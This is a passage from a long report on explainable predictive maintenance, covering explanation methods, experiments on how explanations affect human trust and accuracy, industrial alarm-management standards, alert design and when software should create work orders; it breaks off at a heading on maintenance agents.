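| Contrast with another diagnosis | Worn bearing rather than misaligned shaft, because vibration is strong at the bearing's frequency and weak at twice the shaft speed |
| Change that would reverse the prediction | No alert if vibration were below 6 mm/s |

Feature weights are the most common type of explanation in research. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance: A Survey of Current Methods* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 102 papers and found that SHAP was by far the most used method. SHAP divides a prediction among the readings that produced it, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Suppose the model's estimate for a pump is 1% with neither reading, 7% with vibration alone, 3% with temperature alone and 15% with both. Vibration adds 6 points if it comes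 first and 12 if it comes second, so its weight is the average, 9. Temperature adds 2 or 8, so its weight is 5. The weights add up to 14 points, the difference between the estimate for this pump and the estimate for an average one.

The weights in an explanation can still add up when the vibration sensor is loose, because they describe the model's arithmetic, not the bearing's condition. Some methods, including the popular LIME, don't describe even the arithmetic reliably. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case, using random variations of that case. Jalali, Rauber and Lampert, who worked on predictions of machine health, point out that this random sampling makes the explanations unstable. A planner who opened the same alert twice might therefore see two different sets of weights.

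A decision rule is easier to check because it contains thresholds, and anyone can look up whether the bearing is above 70°C. But a model may combine thousands of such rules, so an explanation short enough to read usually omits most of them.

Researchers call a comparison with normal values a normative explanation. It need not explain the model's reasoning, but it saves the reader from looking up what is usual for a given pump. The comparison is useful only if the normal range is accurate. If the plant raised the pump's speed last month and the software still uses the old range, healthy readings will look alarming.

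A technician who suspects a misaligned shaft is likely to ask why the model chose a worn bearing instead, and contrastive explanations address that question. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) contrast the AI's choice with the mistake a person is likely to make.

A counterfactual is a change that would reverse a prediction. Software finds one by searching for the case most similar to the real one that falls on the other side of the threshold. *Explainable Anomaly Detection* (2024) applies the method to bearing data and notes that people cannot always make the suggested changes. Nobody can set a bearing's vibration to 5 mm/s, and lowering the reading with fresh grease may only hide the damage.

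### The Toronto experiments

Researchers at the University of Toronto have tested all five kinds on people, using a simulated maintenance task for a hydraulic system. Quispe, Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020) built the platform because very few existed for such experiments.

In *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021) recruited 24 chemical engineering students for 48 trials each. In each trial, the software estimated whether a valve, pump or cooler was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing, and the student then gave their own estimate. The software gave no explanation in 12 trials, feature weights in 12, decision rules in 12 and both in 12.

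The software was wrong in eight trials. In four it used a sensor that the fictitious company's rules did not allow, and in the other four it gave a reading the wrong weight. None of the explanations made a statistically significant difference, even though one of them, feature weights, listed the sensors and their weights and so should have suited these errors very well.

| Display, compared with no explanation | Odds of a correct estimate | Odds of rejecting a wrong estimate |
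|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | 1.52 (0.99 to 2.3) | 1.43 (0.60 to 3.4) |
| Decision rules | 0.96 (0.64 to 1.5) | 1.30 (0.55 to 3.1) |
| Both | 1.23 (0.80 to 1.9) | 1.43 (0.60 to 3.4) |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the explanation. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors, and they are very wide. If students without explanations rejected half of the wrong estimates, an odds ratio of 1.43 means those with feature weights rejected about 59%. The interval runs from 37% to 77%, so feature weights could have made students noticeably worse or much better at rejecting wrong estimates.

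With each display, the 24 students had only 48 chances in total to reject a wrong estimate. Reliably detecting a rise in the rejection rate from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 chances per display if the decisions were independent. Comparing each student with themselves reduces that number, but probably not to 48. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues conclude that they found no evidence for the common belief that showing a decision aid's reasons improves performance. That is correct, but it doesn't establish that explanations don't work. The explanations had no significant effect on trust, workload, confidence or response time either.

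The study's design may also have limited how much explanations could help. To remove differences in background knowledge, the researchers taught every student to read five sensor values, look up the probabilities in a table, and average them. The table was on the screen in every condition, so students could work out the right answer without an explanation. The usual argument for explanations depends on readers having knowledge that the model lacks, but here the researchers had made everyone's knowledge the same. They had also simplified the model and assigned the weights by formula, so students did not see the untidy explanations that a real model might produce.

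Later experiments on the hydraulic task had better results with other kinds of explanation. Gentile, in *Publications*, summarises one from 2023 with 24 participants. Participants decided faster and reported less workload when the explanation included a comparison with normal values. When it also included a contrast with another diagnosis, they became better at telling correct estimates from incorrect ones as well.

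For accountability, the improvement from contrast matters more than the time saved. People may decide faster because the screen saved them a search, or because they checked less. Participants saw the contrast along with the normal values, so the result can't show what contrast would do alone.

The 2025 follow-up, also with 24 participants, added counterfactuals to the other two types of explanation. Participants raised fewer false alarms themselves, and may have decided faster and with less effort. Gentile describes the improvements as minor and advises caution about the savings in time and workload.

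There are reasons to be cautious about all three experiments. If 24 people each try two displays, researchers can reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for a change to a screen. Studies this small also tend to overestimate the effects they find. Studies like these measure several things at once, and with five unrelated measures and no real effects, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. A plant could reasonably try contrastive explanations based on this work, but it would be unwise to relax its inspections because of them.

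### Trust that does not follow accuracy

An experiment on diagnosing anomalies is more favourable to explanations. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) divided 30 people into three groups, whose AI assistant had high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone did one session with explanations and one without. They performed better with explanations, as measured by how many anomalies they diagnosed correctly and how quickly. More worryingly, they also trusted the assistant more and were more confident in their answers.

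The assistant's accuracy affected performance and confidence but had no significant effect on trust. If that is right, explanations made people trust the assistant more, while its accuracy made little difference. A plant that introduced explanations and then surveyed its staff might therefore attribute their trust to the quality of the software when the explanations had produced it. However, the study was less able to detect an effect of accuracy than an effect of explanations. Each person experienced both sessions but only one level of accuracy, so the test for accuracy compared separate groups of about ten people and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

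### Factory workers and heatmaps

The best factory evidence in favour of explanations comes from product inspection, not maintenance. Senoner and colleagues ran an experiment at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland, with 48 workers who averaged almost 14 years' experience. Each had 35 minutes to judge 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100, and were told that a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that coloured the suspicious part of the board.

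| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Accurate AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Average time per image | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards that workers approved and the share of defective boards that they rejected. The heatmap improved it by 7.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 12. About three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps scored higher than the AI alone, which scored 95.6%. As the researchers had claimed, workers with heatmaps followed more of the accurate predictions and overruled more of the wrong ones.

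The evidence on overruling is more limited than it appears. The AI's published scores imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 images, so the percentages would correspond to 126 of 130 decisions with the heatmap and 95 of 110 without it. The difference is statistically significant, but five other mistakes might have been harder to spot.

A heatmap is also easier to check than an explanation of a pump alert. It points to a place on the board where the worker can check for an existing, visible defect, such as a missing component. Feature weights point to a vibration reading, which is only indirect evidence about a bearing inside a housing, and the failure may be weeks away.

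Expertise seems to have mattered less than one might expect. When the researchers repeated the task online with people who had no factory experience, the heatmap still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. Anyone can compare a coloured patch with a picture of a good board. The experiment therefore supports the claim that explanations help when they direct people to something they can quickly check for themselves, which is narrower than the usual argument for explanations.

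### The average effect

The Siemens effect, roughly one standard deviation, is unusually large. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from many fields and found that explanations improved performance by an average of only 0.09 standard deviations over predictions alone, with a confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.16. That average is less than a tenth of the Siemens effect and would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. People who received AI predictions with explanations did better than people with no AI help by about half a standard deviation, but most of that gain came from the predictions.

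Even this estimate may be too high. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies least at risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those most at risk. The type of explanation made no clear difference, which gives some reason to doubt that contrastive explanations are generally better than feature weights. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people tried several displays, so the estimate is independent of Rajabiyazdi's experiment and the one by Dutta and colleagues. It covers tasks with two possible answers, and explanations could easily help a lot on some of these tasks and do harm on others while still producing an average this small.

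Rajabiyazdi's review of 46 experiments, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, also found little evidence that disclosing information about automated systems works as a general design principle. Many of the experiments were too different to compare, and Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed their quality or checked for publication bias.

### Convincing explanations of wrong predictions

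Suppose the vibration sensor on a coolant pump has worked loose. The readings rise, the model sends an alert, and the explanation correctly attributes the alert to rising vibration. A technician knows that rising vibration is a classic sign of bearing wear, so the explanation seems plausible even though the pump is healthy. Checking the explanation against general knowledge about pumps will not expose the error, because the model's reasoning is sound but based on a false reading.

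The explanation can also lead a technician to count the same evidence twice, because it comes from the same sensor data as the alert.

In other cases the explanation misdescribes the model. A simplified explanation may leave out the reading that decided the prediction, or list a temperature that barely affected it. The technician might then reject a true alert because the temperature looks harmless. People may also mistake a feature's high weight for evidence that it causes the fault. If temperature has a high weight, a technician may improve the pump's cooling, although the heat is a symptom of a worn bearing.

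In Senoner and colleagues' second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either an AI score alone or a score and a heatmap explaining it. The heatmap raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. Radiologists who had it followed 82% of the AI's accurate predictions, compared with 72% for those who didn't. But they overruled only 51% of its wrong predictions, compared with 58%. The second difference may be due to chance, though the researchers had expected the heatmap to make radiologists overrule more of the wrong predictions.

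Accuracy still improved because the AI was right on about 45 of the 50 images. With the heatmap, each radiologist made on average about four more correct decisions on those images and about a third of a decision fewer on the rest. Maintenance alerts are right much less often. On the coolant pump, even an explanation that merely persuades people might pay for itself, because a failure costs so much more than a repair. On the newer pumps, where less than 2% of alerts are true, each extra repair it prompted would lose the plant about 1,100 euros on average.

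People with less knowledge are easier to persuade. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports on a 2026 experiment in which clinicians and members of the public diagnosed skin conditions with AI help. Members of the public did better with explanations, but mostly because they deferred to a good model. They trusted explanations written by a language model whether or not these were right, and found vague ones more convincing. The clinicians caught the AI's errors and did best when they saw a prediction without an explanation.

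The study's lead author, Orson Xu, suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while other people use the explanation to form an opinion. Participants who saw the explanation before making their own diagnosis also deferred to the model more. The two groups had different tasks, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. Still, fluent written explanations are now easy to add to maintenance software, and they would probably appeal most to a new operator who has nothing to compare them with.

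### What a technician can check and a student cannot

The students in Toronto could compare one part of the screen with another, but a technician can inspect the pump itself. They can take a vibration reading with a handheld instrument that doesn't depend on the fixed sensor, and check whether the sensor's mounting is loose. They can also listen to the bearing, compare the pump with an identical one beside it, and ask the operator whether somebody changed the speed that morning. These checks provide evidence that the model didn't have, which the usual argument for explanations requires.

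An explanation can make such checks quicker by showing where to start. In the earlier example, 1,000 machine-weeks produced nine true alerts and about 50 false alarms. Suppose loose sensors caused 20 of those false alarms. If the explanation points to the vibration sensor, the technician knows which reading to repeat, and a handheld check could rule out all 20 without anyone opening a pump. The share of true alerts among those remaining would then rise from 15% to about 23%. Explanations might save more time for the truck technicians that Harris and Yellen studied, who had far too many readings to repeat them all.

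The laboratory results may therefore underestimate how much explanations could help in a plant, but they may also overestimate it. A good technician might check the sensor after any vibration alert, so the explanation would add nothing. A technician with forty open alerts might read a plausible explanation and skip checking the machine. No experiment described here let maintenance technicians check real machines, so there is no good evidence on which effect is larger.

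A plant can present an explanation as a list of things to check instead of an argument for the repair. For the pump, the list could include repeating the vibration reading by hand, inspecting the sensor's mounting, and confirming the speed. The technician could also note a first impression before opening the explanation, which might reduce the deference that Zewe describes. Noting it takes a few seconds per alert, so it makes sense for a critical pump but probably not for a fan.

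A plant can also test explanations on its own staff, using old alerts whose inspection findings are known. It would hide the explanations from a random half of the technicians and count how many true alerts and how many false alarms each group accepts. The test should include plenty of false alarms, because the main weakness of the Toronto and Siemens experiments was that they included only a handful of wrong predictions. The plant should also record confidence separately from accuracy, as researchers at Mississippi State University did in a driving simulation where people identified vehicle faults using graphs, text, both or neither. If explanations make technicians more confident but no better at rejecting false alarms, the plant should not accept "the explanation looked right" as a reason for skipping an inspection.

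## How alerts and dashboards shape the response

A correct prediction is of little use if nobody can find it among hundreds of other messages. The best-known example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, which involved control-room alarms rather than predictive maintenance.

An electrical storm that morning started a fire at the refinery and disturbed several of its units. Operators tried to keep running the catalytic cracker, which turns heavy oil into lighter products. A valve that should have drained liquid from one of the cracker's columns was shut, but the control system showed it as open. The column filled, and liquid eventually spread into the flare system, which normally carries waste gas away to burn. About five hours after the trouble began, a corroded flare pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded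 and injured 26 people.

In the last 11 minutes, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nearly nine in ten of the plant's configured alarms were high priority, so the operators could hardly use the priority label to choose between them. The screens also lacked an overview of the process. A display comparing the flows into and out of the column might have shown that liquid was entering but not leaving, regardless of what the valve's indicator showed.

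*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the investigation report by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, lists too many alarms and the missing overview among the causes. It also lists poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and the attempt to keep the unit running when operators should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would not have opened the valve, but they would have given the operators a better chance of working out that it was shut.

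### Alarm targets and where they come from

HSE recommended that safety-critical alarms stand out and that operators get no more alarms than they can effectively monitor. It also recommended that the safety of a plant not ultimately depend on someone responding to an alarm. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, later research for HSE concluded that the problems at Texaco were widespread in industry.

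That research became the main basis for EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 followed. In *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, Atkinson (2015) describes such guidance as effectively mandatory in high-hazard industries. A basic principle is that every alarm needs a defined response. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that operators need enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse.

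IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets out the numerical targets and marks which standard each comes from.

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor | Source of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 | ISA, IEC, EEMUA |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 | ISA, IEC |
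| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% | ISA, IEC |
| Alarms active for a long time, such as 24 hours | Under 5 | More than 20 | ISA, IEC (EEMUA: under 10) |
| Alarms by priority | 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | – | ISA, IEC, EEMUA |

An alarm flood begins when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five per ten minutes. The operators at Milford Haven each got about 125 alarms per ten minutes. The standards also allow an operator to "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it subject to controls such as a time limit.

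The target is one alarm in ten minutes because an operator needs about that long to assess the problem, act, and see the process recover. This reasoning is sensible, but the agreement between the standards is weaker evidence than it looks, because ISA largely adopted EEMUA's values. The 1999 guide also set a target for how useful operators find their alarms, and warned that it was based on industrial experience rather than theory. Atkinson found that the 2013 edition repeated this target without the warning.

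Uhack (2010) later tested the rates at Louisiana State University in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*, with 39 volunteers handling alarms on a pipeline simulator. The volunteers coped about equally well with one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, but much worse with 20. The 2015 journal version recommends a limit of one alarm a minute, which matches the standards' target for peaks but is ten times their target for the average.

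In a second experiment, refinery operators and pipeline controllers worked for an hour at 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that they took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At the highest rate, a new alarm arrives every 20 seconds, so the backlog grows by about seven alarms every ten minutes.

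The researchers conclude that the standards' targets are conservative. But the participants only had to respond to alarms, while a real operator also has to control the process, talk to colleagues and keep records. The experiments therefore indicate an upper limit on workload rather than a comfortable level.

A low average alarm rate doesn't ensure that operators take alarms seriously, either. Explosions at an Australian gas plant in 1998 killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. According to HPOG, an oil and gas human-factors group, operators there routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day. If one console received all of them, that is only two or three every ten minutes, not far above the rate EEMUA's 1999 guide called manageable.

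### What carries over to predictive alerts

A predictive alert isn't an alarm in the sense of these standards. It may give someone two weeks to deal with a worn bearing, so it doesn't need an immediate response. The current edition of the guide, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), has separate sections for alerts, events and prompts.

Alerts, like alarms, should each have a defined response, but the right response to an alert may be to wait. Unless the software records the decision, the screen looks the same whether a planner has decided to repair the coolant pump on Saturday or has forgotten about it. An alarm that stays active for a day suggests a problem with the plant or the alarm, but an alert may properly stay open for three weeks. A better measure than time open is therefore how many alerts have passed the date by which someone had to decide.

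The reasoning behind the rate limit also applies here, though the number doesn't. If checking an alert and recording the result takes two hours, and a technician has eight hours a week for this work, the limit is four alerts a week. The 100 pumps in the earlier example produce about six. After ten weeks, about 19 alerts would be unchecked, nearly three of them for pumps that were about to fail. The plant has to find more hours, make the check quicker or change the alert threshold. Otherwise the technician will choose which alerts to skip, probably without leaving a record.

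HSE's warning against depending on an operator's response applies even more strongly to predictive alerts, because a model can miss a failure. A plant that installs them should keep the pump's ordinary temperature alarm and automatic shutdown.

### Who receives the alert

Unlike an alarm, which sounds at a console where somebody is on duty, an alert can arrive in a shared mailbox, where each reader may assume that another will deal with it. Sending the alert to one named role avoids this. The others can still see it, but they should also see whose decision it is.

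Who should receive an alert depends on the next step. If that step is a handheld vibration reading, the alert could go straight to a technician. If it is deciding whether to do the work on Thursday or Saturday, the alert should go to the planner, who knows about both the parts and the production schedule. The machine operator is often the nearest person and can make the first check. But an alert that stays open for three weeks will span dozens of shifts, so someone whose responsibility continues beyond a single shift should keep track of it.

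This argument is based on how maintenance work is organised, not on an experiment. A plant could test it with little effort by sending alerts for half its machines to the planner and the rest to a shared list, then comparing how long decisions take under each arrangement.

### Grouping by machine and ranking by consequence

One worn bearing can raise a pump's vibration, its temperature and the current its motor draws. If each produces an alert, the planner sees either three problems or one problem that three pieces of evidence seem to confirm. Grouping the alerts under the pump shortens the list and makes it clearer that they may have one cause.

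Grouping can also hide new faults. If the planner has already dealt with the bearing alert, a new electrical fault on the same pump may go unnoticed in the same group. An alert for a different kind of fault should reopen the group. The screen should also link machines that depend on each other, much as an overview would have done at Milford Haven. A 15% risk on the coolant pump is far more serious if its standby pump has an alert too, but a list sorted by machine number could put the two on different pages.

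The IChemE Safety Centre recommends starting most alarm clean-ups with "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and needlessly, because fixing a few of them removes much of the alarm load. If the mix of alarm priorities is far from the target, it recommends a fuller review instead. A maintenance team can find its own bad actors by listing the ten sensors that produced the most alerts each month. Some of these sensors will be on machines in poor condition, and others will be loose.

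The order of the list matters as well. Here are four invented alerts, sorted by the chance of failure:

| Machine | Chance of failure this week | Cost of a failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation fan | 60% | €1,000 | €600 |
| Conveyor motor | 40% | €10,000 | €4,000 |
| Coolant pump | 15% | €50,000 | €7,500 |
| Press gearbox | 3% | €400,000 | €12,000 |

Sorting by expected loss reverses the list. A planner who starts at the top and only has time for two machines would deal with €4,600 of expected loss in the first order and €19,500 in the second. In the experiments described earlier, people responded too weakly to the cost of a failure, which is a good reason to have the software do this multiplication. Alerts for failures that could injure someone should appear separately at the top, because the plant should not weigh injuries against the cost of a fan.

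The Louisiana experiments provide some evidence on how the order of a list affects the response, though they tested grouping by priority rather than by machine. At 20 alarms in ten minutes, volunteers were significantly faster when the display grouped alarms by priority than when it listed them in order of arrival. They gained time on urgent alarms by neglecting minor ones.

About 80% of the professionals in the second experiment preferred the grouped display, but it helped them less than it helped the students, possibly because only 5% of the professionals' alarms were high priority. Even at 30 alarms per ten minutes, they received only one or two high-priority alarms. The students' alarms were split evenly between three priorities, so they received more than three high-priority alarms at just 10 alarms per ten minutes. Grouping by priority may therefore help most when many high-priority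 alarms arrive together.

These experiments measured response times in seconds, but a planner usually has hours or days. The planner's most likely mistake is choosing the wrong job, which a faster response wouldn't prevent.

### Graded warnings

A yes-or-no alert discards information that the model already has. The earlier example of 1,000 machine-weeks compared three alert thresholds for one model. The same thresholds can divide the alerts into grades:

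| Grade | True alerts | False alarms | Chance that the pump will fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| Medium | 3 | 40 | 7% |
| Low | 0.8 | 148 | 0.5% |

A single alert at the middle threshold merges the high and medium grades into 59 alerts that all appear to carry a 15% risk. If the crew can inspect only 16 of those pumps, it would find six that are failing by using the grades, but only two or three by choosing at random.

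In the truck study, high-severity alerts raised the chance of a repair far more than medium-severity ones did. However, fleet managers had chosen which types of alert to call severe, and those may have deserved more attention anyway, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the label.

Grades are useful only if they lead to different actions or a different order of work. For the pump, a high grade could mean an inspection today and a medium grade an inspection this week. The crew could check low-grade pumps on its normal rounds, since a special visit is barely worth making.

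Whoever grades the alerts has a reason to grade them too high, because a manager is more likely to blame an engineer for a failure labelled "low" than for a false alarm labelled "high". This may be how a plant ends up with nearly all its alarms at high priority. In the pump example, 8% of the alerts get the top grade, fairly close to the 5% in the alarm standards. If that share rises to 30%, the engineer should find out whether the pumps are in worse condition or the grading has become less accurate.

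False alerts also remain a problem in aviation. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported in October 2026 that maintenance companies were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk.

### Deadlines, suggested checks and escalation

The most useful date on an alert is often the deadline for a decision, which can be much earlier than the predicted failure. If a bearing is forecast to fail in two to six weeks and the plant wants to replace it within two weeks, a spare that takes nine days to arrive must be ordered within five days. A planner who sees "two to six weeks" may reasonably put the alert aside until next week, but one who sees "order the bearing by Tuesday" probably won't.

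A deadline also lets the planner wait safely. The planner can postpone the decision until Tuesday without anyone wondering whether the alert has been forgotten, provided the software shows it again earlier if the vibration rises.

Human Factors 101 suggests asking of every alarm what action the person needs to take, what happens if they miss it, and how long they have. For a predictive alert, that action should usually be a check that could change the decision. A technician can start at once on "repeat the reading by hand at the motor-end bearing", but would first have to work out where to start if the alert only said "investigate vibration". Because the technician may stop after the suggested check, the alert should also state what a normal reading would and wouldn't rule out.

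Alarm systems distinguish between acknowledging an alarm and solving the problem. On a traditional panel, acknowledging an alarm silences the sound and turns the flashing light steady, but the light stays on until the reading returns to normal. Maintenance software needs a similar distinction. Clicking "seen" can stop the reminders, but the alert should stay visible until someone has recorded a decision and then what they found.

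If nobody decides in time, the alert should go to someone else with the authority to act. An alert that needs a decision today might pass from the planner to the reliability engineer at noon and to the production manager at two o'clock. If the forecast gives three weeks, the steps could be days apart. The software should pass an alert on only when nobody has made a decision. If it does so whenever a machine is still unrepaired, people who have good reasons to wait will keep getting alerts.

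Escalation can't make up for a shortage of staff. If the crew can check four alerts a week and receives six, the other two will go to a manager, who will soon start ignoring them. Frequent escalations are a sign that the plant should revisit the workload or the alert threshold. Escalation records also help later because they show who knew about each alert and when.

### Silencing and closing an alert

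When a machine is deteriorating slowly, a silenced alert should come back when its time limit expires, or sooner if the machine's condition gets worse.

Operators should have to give a reason when they close an alert, but the reasons they can choose from affect how useful the records are. Atkinson tested the questionnaire that EEMUA recommends for judging alarms, in which operators put each alarm into one of five categories: action, check, noted, little use or nuisance. Qualified operators from one British plant worked through scripted emergencies on a realistic simulator. Thirteen of them rated the same 28 alarms in one scenario, and six rated the same 23 in another.

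Operators in both groups agreed very little about which alarms were nuisances. The groups scored 0.18 and 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67, even for tentative conclusions. These operators had similar training and saw the same alarms in the same circumstances, so one operator's opinion that an alarm is a nuisance is weak evidence about the alarm itself.

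The menu for closing an alert should record facts rather than opinions. Two technicians may disagree about whether an alert was "useful", but they should agree on whether anyone opened the pump and found a pit in the bearing. The menu also shouldn't have "false alarm" preselected, because a busy person will often accept the default.

### What users make of maintenance dashboards

Complaints about maintenance software are common. *Development and Usability Evaluation of VulcanH, a CMMS Prototype* (Robatto Simard, Gamache and Doyon-Poulin, 2024) cites a survey of 133 petrochemical maintenance staff who were dissatisfied with their software, and interviews in which ten experts from different industries named similar faults, including poor decision support and high complexity. Some users call such systems "black holes" because they take in large amounts of data and return very little.

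The researchers built VulcanH, a prototype for planning maintenance on underground mining vehicles, and tested it with nine maintenance experts from five Canadian mines. Each expert twice planned a week's work for a fictitious fleet. In one version, they chose the machines and jobs themselves from a list of scheduled maintenance. In the other, the software estimated each machine's remaining running hours, suggested which machines and jobs to prioritise, and generated a schedule that the experts could change.

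The experts liked both versions, rating the ordinary one 2.00 and the predictive one 2.28 on a scale from −3 to 3. The difference was well within the margin of error. Their stated willingness to rely on the predictions averaged 4.83 out of 7.

The nine experts also ranked four ways of presenting a forecast of remaining life: the number of hours alone, the hours with a confidence score, those two plus a suggested action in plain English, and all three plus a graph and a timeline. The researchers expected the plain-English version to rank first, but six experts preferred the version with the graph and timeline, and the bare number came last. However, two experts found the graph hard to understand, so it would be wise to show the suggested action first and let people choose whether to open the graph.

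The predictions in VulcanH were invented for the test and always reliable. An expert who accepted every suggestion without looking would have done as well as one who checked them all, so the study can't show whether the display helps people notice a bad prediction. The experiments on explanations also showed that a preference for more detail doesn't mean the detail improves decisions. A useful next test would give planners the same screens with some wrong predictions mixed in.

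In *Beyond the Screen*, a master's thesis at Aalborg University in Denmark, Ahmed (2025) concludes that users resist or misinterpret even well-designed predictive maintenance dashboards when the dashboards don't suit them. This is plausible, but the thesis has little evidence for it. Ahmed relied on a supplier's brochures and on questionnaires answered by two users, a maintenance supervisor in Australia and an engineer in Bangladesh. Both were mostly positive. The engineer at first had trouble reading trend graphs and colour-coded signals, which is a reason to train new users but little evidence of resistance.

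One user said the team began using the dashboard regularly after management included it in performance reviews. This is effective at getting people to open the dashboard, but it rewards them for looking at it whether or not their decisions improve.

### Rewriting a poor alert

Imagine that the planner's screen shows this line on Thursday at 08:10:

**P-104 VIB ANOMALY 0.95 HIGH**

The planner has to know that P-104 is the coolant pump. The 0.95 looks like near certainty, but a model trained as described earlier can give that score to a pump with a 15% chance of failing. "High" could refer to the vibration, the risk or the priority. The message contains no action, date or owner, so the easiest response is to leave it for someone else.

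A usable version could read:

**Coolant pump, line 2: possible bearing wear. About 15% chance of failure within a week. Inspect today. Planner to decide by 15:00.**

Opening it would show the rest:

| Detail | What the planner sees |
|---|---|
| Usual risk | About 1% a week for this type of pump |
| If it fails | Line 2 stops, at a cost of about €50,000 |
| First check | Repeat the vibration reading by hand and check the sensor's mounting |
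| Then | Inspect the bearing, even if the second reading is normal |
| If the bearing is failing | Replace it today, for about €2,000 |
| If nobody can inspect it today | Don't wait for Saturday's planned stop without the reliability engineer's approval |
| Related alerts | Rising temperature on the same pump, probably with the same cause |
| If nobody decides | Goes to the reliability engineer at 15:00 |
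| To close | Fault found, no fault found, or not inspected, with a reason |

The planner can send a technician on the basis of the short line alone, and anyone who doubts the alert or wants to delay the work can check the table. Most of the table needs writing only once for each type of machine and fault, but the risk, the deadline and the related alerts have to come from current data, and someone has to keep the costs up to date.

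The advice also depends on the day. If inspecting the bearing meant stopping the production line, the advice in the same alert on a Friday could be to wait for Saturday's stop, because the risk over a single day is low enough. The old alert text would be the same on both days.

A plant can test the new wording on past alerts by showing planners half the alerts in the old format and half in the new. The test should include a few alerts with a wrong cause or an outdated cost, because clear, confidently worded instructions are easier to follow even when they are wrong.

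## When software creates the work order

Even when an alert is clear, the planner still has to write the work order. Software can now do that as well, and can then order the parts or slow the machine. Maintenance software has issued calendar-based work orders without separate approval for decades, but for those orders a person chose the interval and everyone knows when the next job is due. An order based on a prediction can arrive at any time, and it may rest on evidence that nobody has looked at.

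### From suggestion to automatic action

Software can take over the decision about the coolant pump to different degrees:

| What the software does | What the planner still decides | Time to decide | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests replacing the bearing | Whether to write an order, and what it says | Until the alert's deadline | The suggestion sits unread and the pump fails |
| Drafts the order for approval | Whether to approve, change or reject it | Until the deadline, but often a minute or two in practice | The planner approves a wrong order without checking |
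| Issues the order unless someone objects | Whether to stop it | A fixed period, such as four hours | Nobody objects in time to a needless job |
| Orders the part and slows the pump | Whether to reverse what it has done | None beforehand | The action causes harm before anyone notices |

The largest change comes when software starts to issue work orders itself. Jobs that used to wait for the planner to act now go ahead unless the planner stops them, so a planner's absence through illness has the same effect as approval.

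Slowing the pump can cause harm even though someone can always speed it up again. A slower pump moves less coolant, so the software could protect a bearing and overheat the machines that the pump serves. Engineers should set a minimum speed that the software can't change.

A plant can give the software different levels of authority over different parts of a job. The software could order the inspection itself, draft the bearing replacement for approval, and only suggest stopping the line.

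### Approval before action or objection afterwards

Whether a work order needs approval or goes ahead unless someone objects matters mainly for the orders that nobody reads. Suppose the software drafts 100 orders to replace bearings on pumps that each have a 15% chance of failure, and the planner doesn't review 30 of the orders in time. If orders need approval, those 30 pumps keep running unrepaired, which is expected to cost about 5,700 euros more per pump than repairing them, or 171,000 euros in total. If orders go ahead unless someone objects, the plant avoids that expected loss.

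On the newer pumps, where an alert means less than a 2% chance of failure, it is better to require approval instead, because thirty replacement orders that nobody read would waste about 33,000 euros if they went ahead automatically. For both kinds of pump, the best response to an unanswered alert is an inspection, provided the crew has time. Work that could injure a technician, such as opening a pressurised line, should wait for approval even if going ahead automatically would cost less on average.

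The period for objecting to a work order should count only the hours when a named person is on shift. A period that runs from two to six on a Sunday morning is of little use if nobody is there to object. The objection period should also end before the first step that is hard to undo, because an objection saves very little once a technician has opened a pump, for example.

The two rules also leave different evidence. An approval at least has a name attached. When an order goes ahead because nobody objected, the log looks the same whether a planner read it and agreed or never opened it. The software should therefore record "expired unread" separately and treat each objection as an override with a reason.

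### How maintenance agents work

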